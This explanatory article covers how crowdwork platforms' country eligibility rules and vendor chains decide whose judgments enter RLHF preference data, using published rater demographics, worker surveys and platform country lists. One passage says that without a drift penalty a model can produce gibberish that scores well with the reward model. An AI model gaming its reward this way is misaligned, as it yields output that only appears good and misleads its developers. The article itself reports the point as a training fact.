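# How crowdwork platform geography shapes whose preferences train language models

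## How do human judgments enter a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. After this stage, the model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only this first stage of training gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave only the name and the dates of two terms.

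Human judgments enter a language model largely through people whom AI companies pay to write good answers for the model to imitate, or to say which of two answers is better. These workers are called annotators, or raters when they only judge answers. Many are contractors who work remotely through crowdwork platforms, which are websites that offer paid tasks to people in the countries they accept. The rules on who may open an account, receive a payment or pass an identity check therefore affect whose opinions reach the model, whether or not anyone intended that.

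The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's choices between answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert uses two model replies to this message to illustrate differences of style. Answer A is warm. It sympathises, suggests one quick practice run and tells the user it is fine to rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user that they will be fine and should go over the slides and stop overthinking it. Neither answer contains factual errors.

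A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses between them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of the same name from the chipmaker Nvidia. Its raters picked from six options, ranging from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. Either way, the record used in training is usually just the prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. A collection of these records is called preference data.

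Next comes the reward model. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, a score for how good an answer is. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The reward model gives A the score r_A and B the score r_B, and exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the warm answer scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose the warm answer. With equal scores the prediction is 50 in 100, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

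During training, the penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the warm answer 1 point above the blunt one, it gives the warm answer a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The penalty is then 0.31 if the rater chooses the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater chooses the blunt one. A blunt choice pushes the two scores towards each other, and does so more strongly than a warm choice pushes them apart. Over many records, the gap settles where the predicted probabilities match the share of raters who prefer each answer. In a group where only 40 per cent prefer the warm answer, the best-fitting gap is about −0.4, so the blunt answer scores higher.

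*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are literally a single number. For geography, it matters more that the function Ouyang and colleagues minimised contains the prompt, the two answers and the scores, but no term for the rater. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper, makes a similar set-up explicit by assuming that annotators are drawn at random from a set whose membership is already decided.

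Raters take no part in the last step. The language model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the model for drifting far from where it started. Lambert and Ustalov (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a conference tutorial with the same title as the textbook, explain that without this penalty the model can produce gibberish that scores well. InstructGPT went through this step on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The choice about the nervous presenter can therefore influence replies to people with quite different problems, in conversations that no rater read.

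It is hard to trace how directly a rater's habits affect a model, but Ouyang and colleagues offer one plausible case. Their model, InstructGPT, hedged too much, giving several possible answers to simple questions. They suspected that this was partly because their instructions told raters to reward humility about what one knows. A rater's country is therefore one influence among several. When Ouyang and colleagues ask whom their model is aligned to, they name the raters, the people who write the guidelines, and the customers whose prompts are sampled.

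Training methods have also changed since 2022. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimisation, needs the same human records. For mathematics and code, software can often check the answer. Developers also use other models for part of the judging, which they call AI feedback. Human preference still has its clearest role where nobody can look up the right answer, as with the nervous presenter.

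### Four kinds of work

Comparing answers is one of the jobs that annotators do, and InstructGPT's contractors did all four of the main ones.

Annotators wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the language model to imitate. These answers mostly convey skill and knowledge, such as how to write code that runs or summarize a text accurately. They also reflect some of the writers' taste, because the writers decide how long and how formal a good answer is. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes general annotators from experts such as doctors and lawyers, whom companies hire for their knowledge.

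Comparing replies draws on raters' preferences more than the other jobs do, though how much depends on the prompt. Raters of code in HelpSteer3-Preference had to check comments and coding style, and raters of any subject could search the web to verify a claim. Those checks largely take skill, while choosing between the warm and the blunt reply is almost entirely a matter of preference. Skill and preference also get mixed up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes comparisons as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

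A third group labels harmful content. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes this "rule violation feedback" from preferences, since the annotator reports how far a text breaks a rule that somebody else wrote. The work can be brutal. In a passage on contract workers in Ghana, Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a former content moderator who read up to 700 sexually explicit and violent texts a day. In theory, rule violation labels are close to facts, and some of the yes-or-no questions for InstructGPT fit that description, such as whether an answer contained sexual content. Others, such as whether it denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice, require considerable judgment. Ouyang and colleagues had first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because it required too much speculation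 about how people would use the text.

Finally, people evaluate finished models. The task looks just like comparison and carries preferences in the same way, but the results normally go to the developers, who use them to decide which version is better. Lambert and Ustalov put the cost of the task at roughly five dollars per judgment in 2023. For InstructGPT, the main measure was how often raters preferred its answers. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second set of raters who had produced no training data, and they liked the model about as much as the first set did. This is some evidence that the model was not overfitted to particular individuals, but it is much weaker evidence about people elsewhere, because both sets came from the same vendors. If a country is missing from both the training pool and the test pool, the test cannot show whether its people would have judged differently.

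### From laboratory to worker

A laboratory usually contracts with an annotation vendor rather than hiring raters itself, and the two agree on detailed instructions. Lambert describes a typical order for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, costing around $500,000 at the small end. The schedule is tight because comparisons become less useful as the model changes. They work best when the answers come from the model under development or a close relative. A team on that schedule will presumably use the workers the vendor already has.

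The vendor employs workers in offices, signs up contractors through a crowdwork platform, or does both. Sama, an outsourcing firm with headquarters in San Francisco, employed people in Nairobi to work for Meta until April 2026. A night-shift worker there told Arends (2026), for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that everything except attendance tracking ran on Meta's own software. Crowdwork platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to the vendor Scale AI, sign up independent contractors and pay them by the task. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's review of public sources for the Dutch research centre SOMO, counted at least 30 intermediaries of both kinds that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, but the location of a headquarters does not reliably show where people do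 the work. Some of the work is done in richer countries. The American union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that they too were employed through networks of contractors.

Arends reports contracts that also pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Workers at the end of the chain can be unaware of the companies above them. Privacy International reports that Kenyan annotators on a site called Remotasks did not know it was a subsidiary of Scale AI, and worked on projects with code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst".

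The vendor may also affect the judgments. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI mostly expressed clear preferences, while raters from a second vendor, Translated, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train raters differently, but they add that Translated's prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

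Someone in this chain nearly always knows where the worker is. An outsourcing firm knows where its own office is, and Scale AI sets pay partly by the regional cost of living, so it needs at least a rough location. Less of this information reaches the buyers of the data, and a reward model can be trained without it. Wang and colleagues published the share of annotators from each country for each part of their dataset, which shows that a buyer can get such figures, although their list has Britain under both GB and UK, and Greece under both GR and EL. Ouyang and colleagues, in discussing whom their model serves, note briefly that their contractors mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

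Most companies publish less than that. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta declined to say which annotation services they used, according to Silva. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. The index changed both its questions and the set of companies between those years, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is little doubt that disclosure is low. Lambert, in a November 2026 version of the textbook, knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

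Every stage of collecting judgments can exclude people, mostly for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The laboratory decides which languages it needs; more than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's data was English. The vendor recruits where it already operates, and the platform accepts workers from countries where it can verify and pay them. Quality checks can then exclude more people or discard their ratings. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each pair that lay closest together, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. These are sensible precautions against careless work, but they may not distinguish a careless rater from one who sincerely disagrees.

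A company can thus end up with no judgments from an entire country without anyone at the company deciding to exclude them. The companies hold most of the records needed to find out how often this happens and whether including people from the missing countries would have changed the model.

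## Who is known to have labelled preference data?

The fullest public descriptions of preference raters date from 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet's London AI laboratory, DeepMind, each released a paper on training a language model with human feedback. Each paper had an appendix on the raters. The models are long obsolete, but the appendices are still useful because laboratories have published little like them since.

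### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates had to pass a test in which they flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and ranked model answers from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues did the same tasks and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75 per cent of the time. Candidates also replied to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked the replies out of seven, with six as a rough pass mark.

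The test also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups. For legal reasons it could not hire people by demographic criteria, so it relied on what candidates reported about themselves.

Nineteen contractors, roughly half the team, answered a voluntary and anonymous survey. With so few respondents, the published percentages are less reliable than they look. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent, or four people. Three respondents were American, and there was one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe.

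Ouyang and colleagues describe the team as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, that is true only if Bangladesh, a South Asian country, counts as Southeast Asian. The description may come from the survey's ethnic categories, which included Southeast Asian but not South Asian. Ten of the 19 respondents chose Southeast Asian. Nationality also isn't the same as residence, so a Bangladeshi contractor could have been living in the United States.

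Fourteen of the respondents were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, although the survey came from the company that paid them.

To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each set of answers, so nobody could outvote an unusual opinion. It tried to limit American assumptions by telling raters in the final evaluations that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" isn't necessarily the American one. Instructions like these shift some decisions from the raters to the people who write the instructions. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often choose which values to prioritise, even though annotators apply the labels.

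### American and British raters

Anthropic deliberately drew most of its raters from the United States. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues report recruiting mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdwork platform. They invited US residents with a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workers, but report in a footnote that the data quality was considerably lower.

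That judgment rested on spot-checks, and Bai and colleagues say they did not study the matter systematically. They also mention general and international workers together, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from location and how much from the missing qualification. This is a documented case of a laboratory choosing raters by country, based on fairly limited evidence.

Anthropic's researchers next selected workers for good writing. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers better, so they read the workers' conversations and did not filter workers by their ratings. When the researchers later compared their own ratings with the workers', the two groups agreed only about 63 per cent of the time.

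About 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, received the most important tasks and were in daily contact with the researchers. A larger group of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful answers.

Anthropic also left more to its raters' judgment than OpenAI did. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful and gave them examples of good and bad answers, but largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A rater's background probably matters more under such loose instructions, and these raters' idea of a helpful answer was mostly American. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their reward model can predict users' preferences if the crowdworkers represent those users well.

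The company surveyed both groups and received answers from 28 of the select workers, nearly all of them, and from 115 of the others. Of the select workers who answered, 68 per cent were white and 71 per cent had at least a college degree, compared with 82 and 64 per cent in the larger group. The published results include no question on nationality. Bai and colleagues describe the MTurk workers as US-based but give no country for the Upwork hires, who produced 15 to 20 per cent of the select group's comparisons in a typical week.

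A companion paper from Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), covers 324 people in the United States, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork. Their ethnic makeup was close to the country's, with 79 per cent white compared with 75.8 per cent in census figures. However, 66 per cent had a college degree, twice the census figure of 32.9 per cent.

The raters for Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model, all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language, and 81 per cent were white, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). UK residents who spoke fluent English as a second language were presumably not eligible.

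Google's *LaMDA* (2022) is a borderline case, because its raters scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. Its safety ratings came from 116 participants, while 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers collected conversations. People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers, and Google's researchers acknowledged that the group might not resemble the model's users. Because the researchers removed identifying details to protect privacy, their figures count some volunteers more than once.

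A head count of workers is a poor guide to whose judgments a model learns, because a few workers can produce most of the data. Anthropic collected more than 160,000 comparisons, and early in the project about 20 workers produced some 80 per cent of the data. In the red-teaming project, about 50 of roughly 300 people wrote 80 per cent of the attacks. A survey of the whole group would not have shown whether those 50 all lived in the same state.

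### What developers have published since

Bai and colleagues planned to release their comparisons and regretted that this was not standard practice. They also suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could build a high-quality preference dataset, so that private companies would no longer make these choices out of public view.

In 2023 Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, a model it released for download. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tested annotators on reading, writing and agreement with its guidelines, but doesn't give the annotators' countries.

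Volunteers wrote and rated the messages in OpenAssistant, a dataset from the same year. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 volunteers, working in 35 languages. Of those who answered a survey, 89 per cent were men, and the median age was 26. Recruiting without pay meant that contributors didn't need a bank account that a platform could pay into, but it still brought in a different narrow group, presumably young men with an interest in AI and time to spare.

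Almost nothing is publicly known about who labelled preference data for the models that most people use today. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety document that Anthropic published in May 2025, mentions data work platforms whose workers choose preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. It says Anthropic expects these platforms to pay fairly and keep working conditions safe, but it does not name them or state how many people took part or where they lived.

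The low scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index are consistent with this. The supply chain makes disclosure harder. SOMO linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each, so even a company that wanted to describe its raters might have to combine 15 sets of records, some held by subcontractors.

Nvidia's country figures for HelpSteer3-Preference show that developers can publish this kind of information. But the figures count annotators, and Anthropic's experience suggests that each country's share of the judgments could be quite different from its share of annotators. To know whose preferences a model learned, an outsider would need the number of judgments broken down by country, type of task and language. No leading commercial developer is known to publish that.

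### Evidence from the workers

Unions and researchers have tried to supply the missing information by finding the workers themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports an American survey of 160 data workers. It was published in September 2025 by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a branch of the Communications Workers of America.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* was open to adults who lived and worked in the United States and had held a job involving data for AI in the previous six months. Its organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks between April and July 2025. They also interviewed 15 respondents. A survey like this reaches people who are in touch with colleagues and willing to spend ten minutes describing their job, and it probably over-represents those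 with complaints. It also can't show what share of the world's raters are American, because it excluded everybody abroad.

The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Eighty per cent were white and 52 per cent were women. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. About a third reported a disability. Some interviewees said that illness or caring for relatives kept them from working outside the home. The findings from AWU-CWA and TechEquity are good evidence that Americans were still doing this work in 2025 and that many of them were badly paid.

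The surveys offer weaker evidence about preference data specifically, because respondents' jobs ranged from content moderation to evaluating language models and the headline figures combine them all. Kirn Gill II, who works for Telus, compares two versions of Google's search results side by side. This is a preference judgment, but about a search engine rather than a chatbot.

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays workers to investigate their own workplaces. Between 2023 and 2025 it involved 25 people from ten countries: Syria, Lebanon, Venezuela, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Germany, France and Spain. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that they found participants through relationships built over years and accepted only people with some involvement in organising workers. They required this partly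 for safety, because experienced organisers are better able to handle the risks of describing an employer in public. The project's website gives somewhat different figures, with nine countries overall and 19 workers in six countries for its main set of inquiries.

The project documents workers who appear in no laboratory's appendix, although nobody could estimate the nationality of the average rater from 25 organisers. Roukaya al-Hammada reported on Syrian refugees who annotate data in Lebanon. Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a student and annotator in Syria, made a short film about the work that shows text being marked up on screen. Several of the contributions from Kenya concern social media content moderators, whose work is very different from preference labelling.

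Brown University's map is much broader, connecting 13 labelling companies, 141 customers and 31 countries. The university's *A New CNTR Project Aims To Increase AI's Transparency* (August 2026) announced it as a systematic record of where each labelling company's workers are. Its later article, *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (October 2026), reports that the map only approximates those locations, using the companies' delivery centres. Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate, made the map by combining an original list of these centres with news reports and existing databases of labelling companies and their customers. Ma does not regard it as comprehensive.

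A delivery centre is a workplace that a firm runs, and someone who rates answers from home in Manila doesn't work in one. The method therefore suits outsourcing firms much better than crowdwork platforms. The customers also include retailers and defence companies, which may never have ordered a comparison of chatbot answers.

The number of countries on such a map depends heavily on how its maker counts. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux (2025) found data labour in 43 of 55 African countries, more than the Brown map shows for the entire world. Her study covers 17 major firms, mostly with North American and European clients. Both maps can show that annotation happens in a given place, but not how much of the preference data came from there.

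### Western and educated, or poor and badly paid?

Technical papers on AI often describe the typical annotator as "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), while work on labour conditions more often describes a badly paid person in a poorer country.

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that no method of training on human feedback can be representative, robust and tractable all at once. They say today's preference data comes from about a thousand annotators, predominantly from WEIRD populations, but they cite earlier work for this and have no annotator data of their own. Some of their numbers don't match the record well. They put a typical dataset at 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but Anthropic's had more than 160,000 in 2022, and OpenAI used about 40 contractors, far fewer than a thousand.

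"Western" accurately describes the people who labelled most of Anthropic's data and all of DeepMind's in 2022, but not those who labelled InstructGPT's. Of the InstructGPT labellers who gave a nationality in a survey, only five were American, Canadian or European, and the one European was Albanian.

"Educated" is much more accurate. It describes Anthropic's American crowdworkers and OpenAI's mostly Asian and American contractors, and it appears to describe many platform workers in Europe too. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey that the researcher Ter Hoeven and her team posted as a small task on several platforms. More than 5,000 people completed it. Many were highly educated but had a weak position in the job market, for example because they were migrants or looked after family members. This is unsurprising, since the work requires fluent reading and writing, often in English.

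The description of annotators as badly paid workers in poorer countries best fits kinds of annotation other than preference labelling. In a cross-country study, Casilli et al. (2024) note that platforms and subcontractors often recruit in lower-income countries with a tradition of informal work and weaker labour regulation. They list tasks such as labelling images, sorting items, recording voices and transcribing audio, none of which requires an opinion about which of two answers is better. There is good evidence from the past few years that badly paid workers in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East do this kind of work and much content moderation.

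There is less evidence for preference data. InstructGPT fits in part because its contractors included Filipinos and Bangladeshis, but nearly all of those who answered the survey considered their pay fair. That may be because a rate that is poor in Ohio can be good in Dhaka. Low pay isn't confined to poorer countries either. In 2022 Anthropic paid red-teamers on MTurk $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, and two sets paid $15 to $19. Three years later the median in the union's American survey was $15 an hour, the bottom of that range even before adjusting for inflation.

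So neither description fits preference raters in general. The available evidence suggests that they are educated, and that those who labelled the 2022 datasets worked almost entirely in English. Where they lived depended on the laboratory, even within a single year, and is mostly unknown for the leading commercial models since then.

| Dataset | Who recruited the annotators | Countries on record | Source |
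|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI, through Upwork and Scale AI | Nationalities of survey respondents: Philippines, Bangladesh, United States and seven others | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | Anthropic, through MTurk and Upwork | United States for MTurk workers; none given for Upwork hires | Bai and colleagues |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data (2022) | Anthropic, through MTurk and Upwork | United States | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* |
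| Sparrow (2022) | DeepMind | United Kingdom | *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta, through vendors | None given | Touvron and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers who signed up online | Languages only: 35 | Köpf and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Nvidia, through Scale AI and Translated | Share of annotators from each country | Wang and colleagues |

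## In which countries can people sign up?

AI developers rarely publish where their raters live, but several platforms that supply raters publish the countries where people may register. These lists show who can take part, but they are weaker evidence of who does, because someone with an account may still have to pass a test and find a task open to residents of their country.

Prolific and Mercor name the countries they accept workers from, while Toloka names the ones it excludes. DataAnnotation and Appen advertise only how many countries they cover, and Outlier tells applicants that its projects are available in "limited countries". Companies can change these rules at any time, so a list is reliable only for the date it was made.

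### Prolific's two lists

Prolific finds paid participants for academic researchers and AI developers. In April 2026 it told prospective participants that it accepted residents of 36 countries. Thirty-four belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, and the other two are Brazil and Croatia. The four OECD members that Prolific left out were Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica.

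In March 2026 Prolific gave researchers a longer list of supported countries, which added Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, bringing the total to 40. It named another 16 countries where it had "small participant populations", including India, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines. Colombia was one of the 16, even though the page for participants ruled it out. Both statements could be true, because people in unsupported countries can join a waitlist, and Prolific may contact them if it needs someone with their profile. Some researchers can also bring their own participants to the platform. Researchers may therefore find a few participants in India, even though most Indians who try to register can't.

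The list has probably also changed. SurveyPolice's *Prolific Reviews and Features*, an undated page on a review site, includes South Africa among the accepted countries, but neither 2026 list does.

Prolific accepts participants based on where they live, not their nationality. A Nigerian who lives in London can join, but a participant who moves to Lagos can no longer take part in studies, according to Prolific's *I'm moving countries; can I keep my account?*. If a researcher used Prolific to survey Nigerians about a model's answers, nearly all the respondents would be emigrants, whose views may differ from those of people in Nigeria.

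In December 2025, Prolific explained the limits in its *Participant FAQs* by saying that "certain restrictions and regulations" prevented it from verifying identity documents "with confidence" for some countries. This is plausible, since researchers pay Prolific partly for assurance that participants are real people. But it's hard to see how it explains why Lithuania is missing, an EU member whose neighbour Latvia is on the list. Prolific also hoped to add countries as research on the platform expanded, which suggests that demand from researchers plays a part.

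Living in a supported country isn't enough to get an account. Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* (November 2026 version) says that the company invites people based on supply and demand for their demographic group and expertise. Some people get an invitation within hours, and others wait for months or longer. Waiting longer doesn't improve anyone's chances, because there is no queue.

Prolific describes this as a way to keep the pool balanced and diverse, but the balance depends on which participants researchers ask for. If they want many American nurses and few Hungarian pensioners, Prolific has little reason to invite more Hungarian pensioners. How people hear about the platform may narrow the pool further. In its early years Prolific recruited through social media, flyers on university campuses and a referral scheme, and it still relies mainly on word of mouth, which presumably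 favours people who know someone already on the platform.

### One adult in five

The 36 countries on Prolific's April list contain about a fifth of the world's adults. This estimate uses rounded 2025 figures from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. About 5.8 billion people worldwide were 18 or older, Prolific's minimum age for participants. Among the supported countries, the United States had about 275 million adults, Brazil 160 million, Japan 105 million and Mexico 95 million. The other 32 had about 535 million combined.

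275 + 160 + 105 + 95 + 535 = 1,170 million adults

1,170 million / 5,800 million ≈ 0.20, or 20 per cent

The four extra places on the list for researchers add about 40 million adults and bring the share to 21 per cent. The inputs are approximate, but an error of 50 million adults would change the share by less than one percentage point.

India and China are by far the most populous countries missing from the April list. Together they have more than two billion adults, nearly twice as many as all 36 supported countries combined. The next most populous are Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia.

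Counting the 16 countries with small participant populations as well would raise Prolific's share of the world's adults to about half. Those countries have about 1.7 billion adults, over a billion of them in India. But the share would be the same if each of the 16 had only one participant, so the number of countries on a list, or even the number of people who live in them, is a poor guide to who actually answers.

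Brazil and Mexico together have more than a fifth of the adults eligible to sign up for Prolific, but they could make up a much smaller share of its participants.

### Longer lists on other platforms

Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, accepts people from many more countries. In January 2026 Mercor's *Supported countries* listed about 120 countries and territories by the payment company that serves them, with most under Stripe and six under Wise. A second list named 69 countries whose residents Mercor asked not to start work, including Ethiopia, Russia, Ukraine and Venezuela. The Bahamas appeared on both lists, and mainland China was on neither, although Hong Kong and Macao were supported. Because the supported countries are grouped by payment company, that list mainly shows whom Mercor can pay, and Mercor may have no work for many of those people.

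Toloka, a data company that also runs a platform for AI trainers called Mindrift, instead lists the places it excludes. Its *Eligibility and Geographic Restrictions* (2026), last updated on 27 May, bars residents of 17 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Myanmar, and of parts of Ukraine and Georgia. Toloka attributes these restrictions to sanctions, export controls and other legal requirements. The ban on China also covers its special administrative regions, so people in Hong Kong can join Mercor but not Toloka.

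Toloka also lists 37 places that it can't support for practical reasons. Most are small territories, and a few, such as Bouvet Island, have no permanent inhabitants, but the list also includes Kenya, Switzerland and Taiwan. Toloka says that its identity verification provider doesn't cover these places, or that it has no reliable way to make contracts and payments there. Prolific and Mercor both accept people in Switzerland, so Toloka appears to exclude it because of the services Toloka uses, not because of the country itself.

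Mindrift's "all-access" tasks may be the quickest way into preference work, since they require no CV or entry test. According to Mindrift's *FAQ*, these tasks include picking the better of two AI outputs, and anyone with access to a computer can join. Toloka's geographic restrictions still apply, so a student in Nairobi or Shanghai can't join. A student in Lagos or Dhaka appears to be eligible, although Toloka can require extra checks in some countries and may refuse applicants who don't pass them.

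Eligible countries are harder to identify for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for expert contractors. According to Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024), dated 7 February, the countries where generative AI projects are available may vary by project. Outlier assigns each worker a "Primary Country" and allows them to use the platform only from there. It may check this country against a government identity document. In December 2026, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, Outlier still asked applicants for an identity document and a mobile phone from their country of residence.

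*Accepted Locations* (2025) gives a more specific list for Outlier, but its origin is uncertain. The document is dated 18 April, has no named author and is hosted on Google Docs rather than on Outlier's website. It names more than 100 countries and territories, including India, Bangladesh, the Philippines and Venezuela. It omits China, Nigeria and Pakistan, as well as Kenya, which Scale AI's older platform Remotasks left in 2024. It also excludes the American states of California, New Jersey and New York. The list may have come from a recruiter and may be out of date, so it is only tentative evidence of Outlier's policy.

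DataAnnotation, another platform for training and evaluating AI models, advertised on its April 2026 home page, *We connect human brilliance with artificial intelligence*, that it was available in more than 50 countries. Its other requirements may narrow the pool considerably. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of June 2026, every worker had to be fluent in English and have a PayPal account. Applicants for general projects needed a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and they could take the entry test only once. In eligible countries where few people speak fluent English, these rules could exclude most of the population.

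Appen, an Australian data company, makes the largest claim. In June 2026, CrowdGen's *Where expert contributors shape frontier AI* advertised more than a million members and 200 countries for Appen's platform. The United Nations has 193 member states, so Appen must be counting some territories too. Without a breakdown by country, we can't tell whether the members are spread fairly evenly or concentrated in a handful of countries.

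The table compares the published lists for some large countries, along with Kenya and Switzerland. "Not barred" means that Toloka doesn't name the country as excluded or unsupported, but this doesn't guarantee that it accepts residents of that country.

| Country of residence | Prolific (March and April 2026) | Mercor (January 2026) | Toloka and Mindrift (May 2026) | Outlier, according to *Accepted Locations* (April 2025) |
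|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Small population only | Accepted | Not barred | Accepted |
| China (mainland) | Not listed | Not listed | Barred | Not listed |
| Indonesia | Small population only | Accepted | Not barred | Accepted |
| Pakistan | Not listed | Accepted | Not barred | Not listed |
| Nigeria | Not listed | Accepted | Not barred | Not listed |
| Brazil | Accepted | Accepted | Not barred | Accepted |
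| Bangladesh | Not listed | Accepted | Not barred | Accepted |
| Russia | Not listed | Unsupported | Barred | Not listed |
| Ethiopia | Not listed | Unsupported | Not barred | Not listed |
| Kenya | Small population only | Accepted | Unsupported | Not listed |
| Switzerland | Accepted | Accepted | Unsupported | Accepted |

Mainland China and Russia are the only countries in the table whose residents can't join any of the four platforms. For the other countries, representation depends heavily on which supplier a laboratory chooses. A laboratory that bought all its comparisons through Prolific would get almost none from Pakistan or Nigeria, while Mercor could in principle supply raters from both.

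### From an account to a task

Workers with an account may still see few tasks, because customers can set narrower limits than the platform does. Toloka's customers can require a particular country of residence, citizenship or work authorisation, and Toloka warns that eligibility for an account doesn't guarantee access to any project. Appen says some CrowdGen projects need people from particular places because language, opinions and cultural context vary by location.

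The limits can seem arbitrary to workers. Mindrift's *Paid at-home video task* offered $70 to owners of an iPhone 15 Pro in the United States, Britain, Canada, Mexico, the European Union and India. That task did not involve preferences, but the same kind of limit applies to work on language models. When Mindrift advertised for freelance English-language AI trainers, it accepted only people already living in the country specified in the advert.

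Job boards give a rough idea of how common location limits are. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles from the job boards of companies that hire people to train AI. Ninety-six per cent were remote, but only 18 per cent, or about 900, were open worldwide. At least roughly 3,900 remote roles were therefore not open worldwide.

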